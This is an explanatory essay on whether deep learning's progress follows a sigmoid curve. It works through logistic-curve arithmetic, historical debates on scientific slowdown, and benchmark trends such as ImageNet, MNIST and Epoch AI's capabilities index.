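# Does Progress in Deep Learning Follow a Sigmoid Curve?

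## What a sigmoid is and why deep learning might follow one

Deep learning is the practice of training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It has been the dominant method in artificial intelligence since 2012. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first, then almost in a straight line, and then flattens towards a ceiling. Some researchers argue that a field's progress follows such a curve after a scientific revolution, with fast gains, then a settling down, then small improvements. On this view, deep learning had its revolution in 2012 and is now either close to the flat part of the curve or already on it. Critics have mostly answered that they see no slowing, which is a fair response to the claim that progress has already flattened, but not to the claim that it soon will.

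### How deep learning works and what happened in 2012

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units. In *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the journalist James Somers explains this with a program that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The bottom layer holds one number per pixel, so a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels fills 10,000 units. Each unit passes its number upwards through connections. Every connection has a weight, which is a number that sets how much of the signal gets through. The top layer has two units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog".

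The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training then runs through millions of labelled pictures. For each one, a procedure called backpropagation compares the top layer's output with the right answer, traces back through the layers how much each connection contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody has to specify what a hot dog looks like, whereas with older methods people had to work out by hand which features of a picture the program should use. In *What is deep learning*, the opening chapter of the third edition of their textbook (2025), François Chollet and Matthew Watson list the end of this manual work among the main reasons for deep learning's success.

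The method was already decades old by 2012. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had published their paper on backpropagation in 1986, but the method lacked data and compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. According to *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, neural networks needed about a million times the computing power available in 1990 before they made real progress on hard problems. Graphics chips developed for video games eventually supplied much of that power, and the internet supplied pictures to use as training data.

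Deep neural networks proved themselves in 2012 in a contest based on ImageNet, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. Entrants trained their programs on more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories and then had to label new ones. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports the results. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network and got 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. The runner-up got 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so without the Toronto entry the best error rate would not have improved that year.

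The field switched to deep learning almost at once. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* points out that only one or two of the 2012 entries used deep learning, but they performed far better than traditional techniques seemed able to. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep networks. Hinton later told VentureBeat that by 2013 "pretty much all the computer vision research had switched to neural nets", whereas in 2007 a conference had considered two papers on deep learning too many.

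### The logistic curve

The usual formula for a sigmoid is the logistic curve, which Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe a population whose growth its own size holds back:

h(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here h(t) is the value at time t of whatever the curve measures, K is the curve's ceiling, and the growth rate r sets how steeply it climbs. The inflection point, t0, is when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At t = t0 the denominator is 2, so the curve is at half its ceiling.

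The sigmoid in the table has a ceiling of 100, a growth rate of 1 per year and an inflection point at year 4. The last column shows an exponential with the same starting value and growth rate.

| Year | Height of the sigmoid | Gain in the past year | Exponential from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | – | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 36.1 |
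| 4 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 98.2 |
| 5 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 267 |
| 6 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 726 |
| 7 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 1,972 |
| 8 | 98.2 | 2.9 | 5,362 |

For the first two years, the sigmoid multiplies by about two and a half each year and stays close to the exponential. Around year 4 it adds 23 points a year and is nearly a straight line. From year 6 on it nears its ceiling, and its yearly gains shrink in the same proportions in which they grew. This pattern follows from the equation for the curve's speed, r × h × (1 - h/K), where r is a constant, h is the current height and K is the ceiling. While h is small, the bracket is close to 1, so the curve grows nearly in proportion to its height, as an exponential does. As h approaches K, the bracket approaches zero, and so does growth.

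Half of the curve's rise comes after the inflection point. In the table, the curve gains 38 points in the two years after that point, more than it gains from year 0 to year 3, so being past the inflection point doesn't mean that only small gains are left.

The early part of the curve also contains very little information about the ceiling. If the ceiling is doubled to 200 and the inflection point moved to year 4.7, the first three heights are 1.8, 4.8 and 12.6 instead of 1.8, 4.7 and 11.9. Any noise in the measurements would hide the difference. This is less of a problem with an epidemic, because the ceiling is roughly the number of people who can catch the disease, which a forecaster can estimate separately. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many discoveries are left in a research field.

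### The argument and its early versions

Chollet put the general idea in two sentences in 2017, in *What is deep learning?*, the opening chapter of his textbook's first edition, which Manning published. Progress after a scientific revolution generally follows a sigmoid, he wrote: it is fast at first, it stabilises as researchers "hit hard limitations", and after that improvements are incremental. Spelled out as premises and conclusion, the case for expecting a slowdown runs like this:

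1. Scientific revolutions pass through fast growth, then stabilisation, then incremental gains.
2. Deep learning since 2012 is such a revolution.
3. Its fast phase is over or ending.
4. So we should expect small gains from here on.

The events of 2012 and 2013 make a good case for the second premise. The first is a generalisation about history, which Chollet hedged with "generally". Neither yields a forecast without the third, and Chollet himself disagreed with the third. He thought the field was probably still in the first half of its curve, and he expected a good deal of further progress over the following few years. It is therefore consistent to accept that deep learning follows a sigmoid and still expect rapid progress in the near term.

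Somers suggested the missing premise the same autumn. He argued that deep learning comes down to backpropagation, which was then more than thirty years old. He wrote that "maybe we're at the end" of a revolution that people thought was just beginning. If researchers had already "wrung nearly all we can out of backprop", he wrote, a plateau might follow.

His evidence was partly the weakness of the systems of the day. Changing a single pixel could throw an image recogniser off, and a captioning program that did well with a pile of doughnuts mistook a girl brushing her teeth for a boy with a baseball bat. He also relied on what researchers told him about their field. David Duvenaud, at the University of Toronto, compared it to building bridges before physics, when somebody adds pillars, the bridge stays up, and pillars become the fashion. Hinton complained that most conferences consisted of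 "making minor variations". He was working on a new design for networks, called capsules, which did not yet work.

This is decent evidence that the systems of 2017 had serious faults and that much research was tinkering, but weak evidence that the technique had little room to improve. Backpropagation's age in particular matters less than it seems to, since by Somers's own account computers took 26 years to become fast enough to make the method useful. Chollet and Watson still describe it in 2025 as the central algorithm of deep learning, and their list of the field's achievements now includes fluent chatbots, programming assistants and driverless cars in several American cities.

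It is also unclear where the curve begins. A logistic curve starts slowly, whereas Chollet's description starts with the fast part. The quiet decades before 2012 are the slow start of the curve if the revolution began in 1986, but they precede the curve if it began in 2012. Somers's suggestion depends a good deal on the earlier date, and the data cannot settle which date is right, because that depends on what counts as the revolution.

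### The reply of 2022

By 2022 the slogan had changed from "one-trick pony" to "hitting a wall", a phrase that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, had used in an article that March. On the tenth anniversary of the ImageNet result, VentureBeat asked several of the field's pioneers about this claim. Hinton said deep learning had not hit a wall and called recent progress "amazing". Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, saw "no walls being hit" and thought progress was, if anything, accelerating, citing language understanding, translation and image generation. Fei-Fei Li, who had created ImageNet, called the decade a revolution she could not have dreamed of and said image generators such as DALL-E had arrived sooner than she expected.

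Marcus did not deny the progress, but he complained that it had brought AI no closer to human-level intelligence, because causal understanding, language understanding and reasoning had hardly improved. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accepted that there had been a breakthrough in classifying images but dismissed any larger claim as hype. The two camps were largely measuring different things, since Hinton and LeCun looked at how much systems improved from year to year, while Marcus looked at how far they still were from human-level intelligence.

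In the same interview, LeCun disagreed with people who think it is "just a matter of making those models bigger". He had recently published a design for a different kind of system because he did not believe that current approaches would reach human-level AI. He expected a limit to the technique but saw no slowdown in the field. These views are compatible, but the word "plateau" makes them hard to express together.

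### Three claims in one word

People who say that deep learning has reached a plateau may mean that one technique is exhausted, that each additional unit of input produces less improvement, or that the field is making less progress each year. Only the third claim is the conclusion of the sigmoid argument, but people often treat evidence for the first two as if it supported the third.

When a technique is exhausted, progress in its field levels off only if no replacement arrives in time. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Astral Codex Ten's reply to the slogan that all exponentials become sigmoids, gives the example of the airspeed record. The record kept rising as engines changed from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor to the ramjet. In The Decoder's *François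 Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet has more recently argued that one approach to AI, simply making models larger, has run its course as a route to intelligence, while the field moves towards systems that can adapt to new problems.

Progress can continue at a steady pace despite diminishing returns. Suppose that a model's score rises by 10 points whenever its compute grows tenfold. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 extra units, the next 10 points take 90, and the 10 after that take 900. Each extra unit adds more than a point on average in the first step, but only about a hundredth of a point in the third. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the score still rises by 5 points a year for as long as compute keeps growing at that rate. If compute grew tenfold every year instead, progress would be twice as fast, even though the returns would be the same at any given level of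 compute.

By the same calculation, if the tenfold increase began to take four years because money, electricity or chips ran short, yearly progress would halve even if the technique did not change. Hinton made a similar point in 2022 when he said of the past decade's success that it was "all on the back of the progress in computer hardware". In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet similarly describes science as a whole as making roughly linear progress with exponentially growing resources.

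Testing the claim about yearly progress also requires choosing how to measure progress. Benchmark scores are the traditional choice, but a percentage cannot pass 100, so a curve of scores must eventually flatten even if the field keeps advancing. A newer measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon has no built-in maximum, so the same series of models can look flat on a benchmark and steep on a chart of time horizons.

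## Whether past scientific revolutions slowed after an early burst

Chollet gave no historical evidence for the sigmoid premise in his 2017 textbook, Deep Learning with Python, and the opening chapter of the 2025 edition no longer contains the premise. The historians of science Thomas Kuhn and Derek de Solla Price had proposed related ideas earlier, but neither claimed that discoveries come quickly after a revolution and then become scarce.

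### What Kuhn and Price said about pace

In Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), a field spends most of its time working under a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. Kuhn called this "normal science" and compared it to puzzle-solving. Researchers extend the paradigm to new cases, measure its constants more exactly and work out its unresolved details. Results that the paradigm cannot explain accumulate until some provoke a crisis, and a rival paradigm may then replace it.

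Kuhn's account gives an order of events but no rates of progress. Kuhn also thought normal science was very efficient at solving its problems, because researchers who agree on the basics can stop arguing about them. The number of solved problems could well rise fastest during normal science, even though nobody overturns anything while it lasts.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price showed that the numbers of scientists and journals had grown exponentially for about three centuries, doubling every 10 to 15 years. At that rate there would eventually be more scientists than people, so he concluded that the growth was logistic and had to level off. But he mostly measured the size of science, and population and money would limit the number of scientists even if the supply of discoveries were endless. Applied to deep learning, his argument implies that hiring and spending will slow, but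 it is little evidence about whether ideas will run out. Price also noticed that a new growth curve sometimes begins as an old one flattens. For example, the energy of particle accelerators kept rising because physicists invented new types of machine as the old types neared their limits.

### Chollet's resource argument

In essays from August 2012 and 2017 and an interview from 2019, Chollet explained why he expected discoveries to get harder. He was arguing against the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at an ever faster rate. He argued that science already improves its own tools, including computers and the internet, yet makes roughly linear progress while consuming exponentially more resources.

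The 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming* estimates that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet it judges that physics advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. It argues that this happens because the first people in a field make the discoveries that are both important and easy. In information theory, for example, it holds that no amount of later work will match the 1948 paper that founded the field.

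He supported this with a simulation in which a new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random importance from 0 to 100 and requires a random amount of effort from 0 to 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each has 100 points of effort and uses them on the remaining discoveries that add up to the most importance. Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed an average of 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246.

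Chollet's figures don't fit the exponential decline he described. If each researcher contributed 39% as much as the one before, as the second did, the third would have added only about 120 points instead of 246. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which is close to growth with the square root of the number of researchers (801, 1,133 and 1,387). Under a square-root rule, doubling the total takes four times the effort. Despite these steeply diminishing returns, an exponentially growing workforce would still make exponential progress, at half its own growth rate, until good discoveries ran short. All 100 discoveries take about 5,000 points of effort, so some 50 careers would be enough to make them all. With an exponentially growing workforce, the model therefore produces something like a sigmoid rather than the straight line Chollet wanted from it.

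The sigmoid depends on a fixed pool of discoveries. Chollet knew that real fields gain new problems, such as what to do with transistors once they had been invented. He assumed that discoveries that create new problems become harder to find, just as ordinary discoveries do. He had no data for any of this and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

In the 2019 interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet added that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. A larger research community spends more of its time on communication. Newcomers to quantum mechanics must learn a huge amount before they can contribute, and earlier physicists have already run the cheap experiments. When the interviewer brought up deep learning, Chollet guessed that the number of papers was growing exponentially while the average paper mattered less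 and less, so total progress was roughly linear. He described all this as an intuition, not a proof.

Even if Chollet's guess that progress is linear was right, it did not predict a plateau, because a field making linear progress is still advancing steadily. But he did not always distinguish linear from sigmoidal progress. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a passage from Chollet's 2017 essay saying that self-improving systems tend to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement".

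Crivello objects that civilisation has already gone exponential. Who is right depends partly on the unit used to measure progress, and "scientific significance" has no agreed scale. Computer chess shows why the unit matters. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, found that the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. The rating scale is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of winning of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred to one. The same record is therefore linear in rating points, which seems to support Chollet, but exponential in the odds of winning.

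Chollet also suggested in the interview that society adjusts its spending to keep progress linear, because when progress slows, easier discoveries are left and somebody steps in to make them. If so, the linear trend partly reflects how much people choose to invest, and we can't infer from it what would happen if they suddenly invested far more.

His examples are also flawed because he picked them with hindsight. In August 2012, shortly before that autumn's ImageNet result, he wrote that AI had made slow, linear progress since the 1950s.

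### Falling productivity and the case of Moore's law

Economists have tested part of Chollet's argument with data. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort, fell as the number of researchers grew, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*

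Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) goes through the arithmetic. Doubling every two years means continuous growth of 35% a year, and that rate held from 1971 onwards while the number of people doing transistor-related research rose eighteenfold. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. Output per researcher halved slightly more than four times in four to five decades, or roughly once per decade.

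The result depends on counting a constant percentage as a constant amount of progress. If a chip had 2,000 transistors at the start and 20 million later, growth of 35% would add 700 transistors in the first case and 7 million in the second. That is 0.7 transistors per researcher at the start and almost 400 later, so productivity measured this way rose more than five-hundredfold. The economists' choice to measure percentages is still reasonable, because people who use computers tend to notice a doubling and not the addition of another 700 transistors.

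Productivity fell eighteenfold, but transistor counts continued to grow at the same rate because companies kept hiring. This matters for the sigmoid argument because anyone who had seen the fall in productivity in, say, 1985 and predicted that chips were about to stop improving would have been wrong for decades.

### Asking scientists to rank discoveries

Patrick Collison, a technology entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, tried to measure scientific progress for a 2018 article in The Atlantic. In what UnHerd describes as a round-robin tournament, they showed scientists pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from their own fields and asked which was more important. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* gives the example of a physicist who might be asked to compare giant magnetoresistance, which won the prize in 2007, with the Compton effect, which won in 1927. For each decade,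 Collison and Nielsen calculated how often a discovery from that decade would be judged more important than one from another decade.

Physicists gave their highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed. Ratings in chemistry and medicine held steady or rose slightly. According to the article's summary, reproduced in Nanopolitan (2018), progress is "barely keeping pace with the past" despite vast increases in time and money. Chollet later added a note to his 2012 essay, citing the survey as data for his hypothesis.

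Physics fits the premise fairly well, with a revolution and a burst of discoveries followed by lesser ones, but the evidence is thin. According to The Wolf Report, a personal newsletter, Collison and Nielsen approached about 1,000 physicists at 54 leading universities. Only 93 of them, about 9%, replied, and each judged 20 pairs of discoveries. That makes at most 1,860 comparisons, spread over eight decades. People may also rate a discovery more highly because they met it in a textbook, which favours older discoveries.

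The number of Nobel Prizes doesn't grow with science, either. If physicists today made ten times as many major discoveries as they did in 1925, the committee would still award one physics prize a year, and the survey would still compare one winner with another. The survey therefore tests whether the best discoveries have become more important, but it can miss an increase in their number.

The survey also stops at the end of the 1980s. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), Collison and Nielsen explained that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the prize so far, too few to rate. They found this suggestive in itself. Clancy adds that about 90% of awards before the 1970s went to papers from the previous twenty years, compared with close to 50% by 2015. The drop could be due to fewer great discoveries, a more cautious committee,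 or a longer queue of deserving work.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk avoided expert opinion altogether. In a paper in Nature in 2023 they calculated a score called the CD index for almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported that it had fallen steeply over the decades. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so that later authors cite it without citing the works it built on. The formula is:

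CD = (F - B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. Citations are usually counted for five years after publication. With F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2, the score is (6 - 2)/(6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. Scores range from -1 to 1.

If a paper has no references, B and R are zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that database entries without references largely produced the reported decline. A bug in the plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 from the published histograms, although they remained in the main analysis. In a second database, 97% of the papers with that score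 had no recorded references. Holst and his colleagues then checked random samples of the original documents and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references, which the databases had failed to record.

Such gaps became rarer as record-keeping improved, which lowered the average score. When Holst and colleagues removed the entries with gaps, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references, and the shuffled network showed nearly the same decline as the real one.

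Park's group had already answered the preprint in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025). They said that the critics' data contained three times as many works without references as their own, and that nearly 100 studies had found a decline, some without using citations. Nature published the critique and a new reply on 12 August 2026. VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, though the critique's published title says only that artefacts "can partially drive" it. INSEAD, Park's business school, says that even with the critics' data and model a large decline remains, about equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. It adds that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample are editorials, obituaries, book reviews and children's books rather than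 research.

The check of the original documents is hard to dismiss, and the decline reported in 2023 is probably too large. How much of the decline remains depends on which works belong in the sample, and the two groups have not settled that. More fundamentally, Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, deny that citation patterns capture innovation.

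Even if Park's group is right, their finding gives limited support to the sigmoid premise. They describe breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a fast-growing literature, which is compatible with a constant number of breakthroughs per year. They also average across whole fields over decades, while the premise is about how a single revolution progresses from its start.

### One revolution in economics

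The economist Scott Sumner describes a revolution that did slow after an early burst. In the 1970s, the rational expectations revolution brought into economics the assumption that people use all the information they have when they form expectations, and so don't keep making the same mistake. In a November 2024 post on Econlib, Sumner recalls a professor who suggested in about 1979 that this would eventually lead to much better models of the economy. Sumner doubted it, and thinks events proved him right. By 1979 John Taylor and Stanley Fischer had already combined rational expectations with wages and prices that adjust slowly, which contributed to the New Keynesian school. Sumner writes that macroeconomics has made little progress since then, apart from some work on what central banks can do when interest rates reach zero.

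His explanation is that in highly competitive fields many able people rush to apply a new idea, so the most useful applications come early. This is plausible. Unlike Chollet's account, it says the useful applications run out quickly because so many people are looking for them at once. But the evidence is one economist's view of his own field, and a colleague who values the later work more highly would see less of a slowdown.

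Deep learning attracted such a rush after 2012, but its useful applications did not all come early. In a 2025 chapter, Chollet and Watson date the advances in perception to 2013–2017, fast progress on language to 2017–2022, and the wave of generative AI to the years since. Either the initial supply of applications was unusually large or researchers kept finding new sources of them.

Sumner applied his reasoning to language models and expected severe diminishing returns from training them on more text. The writer Gwern Branwen, who sees "a lot of force" in the S-curve view of science in *Scientific stagnation*, replied below the post that returns in AI had diminished from the start. Developers knew this and had planned for it, he argued, so diminishing returns alone could not explain why progress should falter in 2024 when it had not faltered before.

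### Airspeed and stacked sigmoids

The airspeed record, which Astral Codex Ten uses as an example of successive engine types, shows how progress can continue for decades even as each technique reaches its limit. A propeller-driven Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939, close to the limit for propeller planes. In 1976, a Lockheed SR-71 jet set the current record of about 3,530 km/h.

Past engine replacements are a poor guide to whether another will follow. An engineer in 1939 could have correctly said that propellers were near their limit, yet the air speed record later rose almost fivefold because new engines replaced them. Nobody has had enough reason to pay for another new engine since 1976, although an optimist that year could have expected one because one had always turned up before. A forecaster needed to know the physics of the engine in use and who might fund the next one.

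Adding sigmoids together shows how such a history would look to someone living through it. The curve from the table in the previous section has a ceiling of 100 and an inflection point at year 4. If we add a second curve with a ceiling of 300 and an inflection point at year 10, the total gains 24 points in year 5, 18 in year 6 and 16 in year 7, then 25, 46 and 70 in the next three years. In year 7 an observer would see that annual gains had fallen by a third and that the first technique was at 95% of its ceiling. The second curve will soon overtake the first, but it has contributed only 14 points so far and might be mistaken for noise.

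Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied this idea to the whole history of AI. They took the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted a sum of three logistic curves:

L(t) = a0 + Σ ai / (1 + exp(-(t - mi) / wi))

Here a0 is the starting value, and each wave i has its own ceiling ai, midpoint mi and width wi. They counted a wave as active within two standard deviations of its midpoint, where one standard deviation is πw/√3. By the end of that period the curve has covered about 97% of its height. The fit gave these values:

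| Wave | Ceiling (number of systems) | Midpoint | Active period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 1967–2020 |
| Third (deep learning) | 1,665 | 2024 | 2009–2040 |

Jin and colleagues concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave would fade around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough started another. A separate fit to the number of AI papers also put the midpoint at about 2024. The three-wave curve explained 99.96% of the variance in the historical data, compared with 98.5% for a single logistic curve and 94.5% for an exponential.

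The close fit is weak evidence for the forecast, because a formula with ten adjustable numbers can closely follow a smooth, rising series of 60 points. The data end in 2023, before the fitted midpoint, when the third wave had covered only about 42% of its fitted height. The ceiling is therefore extrapolated from the part of the curve that constrains it least. The fits also conflict. Jin et al. separately fitted systems from universities, industry and collaborations between the two, and got midpoints of 2017.6, 2022.8 and 2021.7. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, so the total could grow fastest in 2024, after all three groups had peaked in speed, only if systems outside these groups made up the difference.

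Another problem is that counts of famous systems or papers don't measure how capable the systems are. Chollet warned in his interview that paper counts only track how many people are working. By this measure, progress would look slower in a year with five famous systems that can do a week's work than in a year with fifty less capable ones.

The forecast depends mostly on the decision to use three waves. Jin and his co-authors treat large language models as an extension of deep learning rather than the start of a fourth wave, and their formula cannot predict one. They acknowledge that earlier waves overlapped, and that researchers developed backpropagation and convolutional networks, which the third wave depends on, during the second. Counting famous systems in 1990 would not have shown how useful those ideas would become.

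There is good historical evidence that progress in an established field tends to take more and more researchers. The evidence is weaker that fields regularly start with a burst of progress and then settle into small gains. It rests on examples such as quantum physics and rational expectations, and the shape of the curve depends on how broadly a field is defined. Propellers follow a sigmoid that ends around 1939, for example, but aircraft kept getting faster for almost four more decades.

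Neither pattern can be used to predict when a slowdown will begin. Yearly progress is research effort multiplied by productivity, so a field slows when its effort grows more slowly than its productivity falls. In the transistor case, productivity halved about once a decade, and companies offset that by doubling the number of researchers about as often. To predict when deep learning will slow, a forecaster would need both rates for deep learning, and they can't be derived from the history of other fields.

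## Test scores since 2012 and the effect of a test's upper limit

The first claims that deep learning was slowing down came within six years of its breakthrough, and they rested on test scores. Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) opens with François Chollet's remark of 18 December 2017 that "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017" for most of the problems where deep learning had brought dramatically better solutions, such as vision and speech. The remark is almost certainly his, since Marcus thanks him for commenting on the draft. Chollet was describing only those problems, and his textbook, also from 2017, placed deep learning as a whole in the first half of its sigmoid. Marcus went further and wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall".

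A blogger who surveyed AI performance earlier in 2017 had similarly concluded that image recognition looked near the top of an S-curve, because ImageNet accuracy jumped in 2012 and then leveled off. The blogger later withdrew the claim in a note at the top of the post, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as it gets close. On language tasks, the blogger saw no clear sign that deep learning was improving scores faster than the existing trend. Fast progress on language began around that time, so the 2017 scores were a poor guide to where the next gains would come from.

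### Why a capped score has to flatten

Suppose researchers remove a quarter of the remaining errors every year, starting from an error rate of 40%. The score rises by 10 points in the first year, 7.5 in the second and only 0.75 in the tenth, even though the researchers remove the same share of errors each year.

The winning error rates in the ImageNet contest show the same effect. The 2012 figure is the Toronto team's result with extra training images.

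| Year | Winning error rate | Drop in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | – | – |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 10.5 | 41% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 3.6 | 24% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.58 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.74 | 25% |

The error rate fell about a fifth as many percentage points from 2016 to 2017 as it did from 2012 to 2013, but in both cases it fell by about a quarter of its previous value.

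Progress slowed somewhat even on this measure. The winning error rate fell by an average of 38% a year from 2012 to 2015, and by 21% a year over the next two years. This gives some support to Chollet's claim about vision, although two years is a short record and the contest ended in 2017.

Progress slowed more clearly on MNIST, an older benchmark of handwritten digits. According to the results on Yann LeCun's website, the best error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, then took roughly another ten to reach 0.23%. The test contains 10,000 digits, so the last figure means 23 mistakes, and a few badly written digits could decide which system holds the record. MNIST is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A saturated benchmark can't show whether the field is still advancing, because a much better system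 would get almost the same score. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%, since some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

High scores can also overstate a model's ability. Marcus describes an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. When scores level off near the maximum on such a test, models may still be far from mastering the skill it was designed to measure.

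### How the scale changes the shape of the curve

Suppose the sigmoid tabulated in the first section, with its ceiling of 100, shows a system's score on a test. Besides counting points or the share of errors removed, we can express the same results as odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, or as the natural logarithm of those odds.

| Year | Score | Odds of a right answer | Logarithm of the odds |
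|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.018 | -4 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.14 | -2 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 88.1% | 7.4 | 2 |
| 8 | 98.2% | 55 | 4 |

The score follows a sigmoid, the odds grow exponentially, and the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line, much as the chess ratings did. The same results can therefore seem to support people who expect a plateau if they plot the score, or people who expect an explosion if they plot the odds, and both plots are accurate.

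The best scale depends on what the system is for. If people use an image recogniser to sort holiday photographs, percentage points are a sensible measure. The improvement from 2012 to 2013 spared them 36 mistakes per thousand pictures, and the one from 2016 to 2017 spared them about seven.

Suppose instead that a job has 30 steps, that each step fails independently at the ImageNet error rate, and that one failure ruins the job. The improvement from 2012 to 2013 would raise the chance of finishing from 0.7% to 2.4%. The improvement from 2016 to 2017 would raise it from 40% to 50%, a gain about six times as large. Small reductions in an already low error rate can therefore matter a great deal when a machine has to work alone for a long time.

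### One scale for many benchmarks

Since every benchmark with a maximum flattens eventually, a long record of progress has to combine several of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Its method comes from item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach behind the index, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

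expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(-α(C - D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the logistic curve again, with capability instead of time on the horizontal axis. The logarithm of the odds is therefore α(C - D), so the index extends the straight-line scale above to many tests.

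Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. Overlapping results let it place the models and tests on one scale. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another model has taken the medium test and a hard one, their scores on the medium test link the easy test to the hard one.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed. Both had an estimated difficulty of 145.4. The first three rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two are calculated with the same formula.

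| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index gains 47 points on ARC-AGI, but a model that improves by the same amount from 160 to 170 gains only about four, because ARC-AGI is nearly saturated by then. On WeirdML, the corresponding gains are 20 and 12 points.

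The size of an ECI point is arbitrary. Epoch AI defined the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale has no upper limit, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it.

A straight line on this index means exponential growth in the odds of a right answer. Each ten-point gain multiplies those odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain also corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

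It would be just as wrong to conclude that AI is becoming exponentially more useful, because nobody has shown that a ten-point gain multiplies a model's value to its users by a fixed factor. Whether the line is straight also depends partly on Epoch AI's assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale relative to others, which could bend the line.

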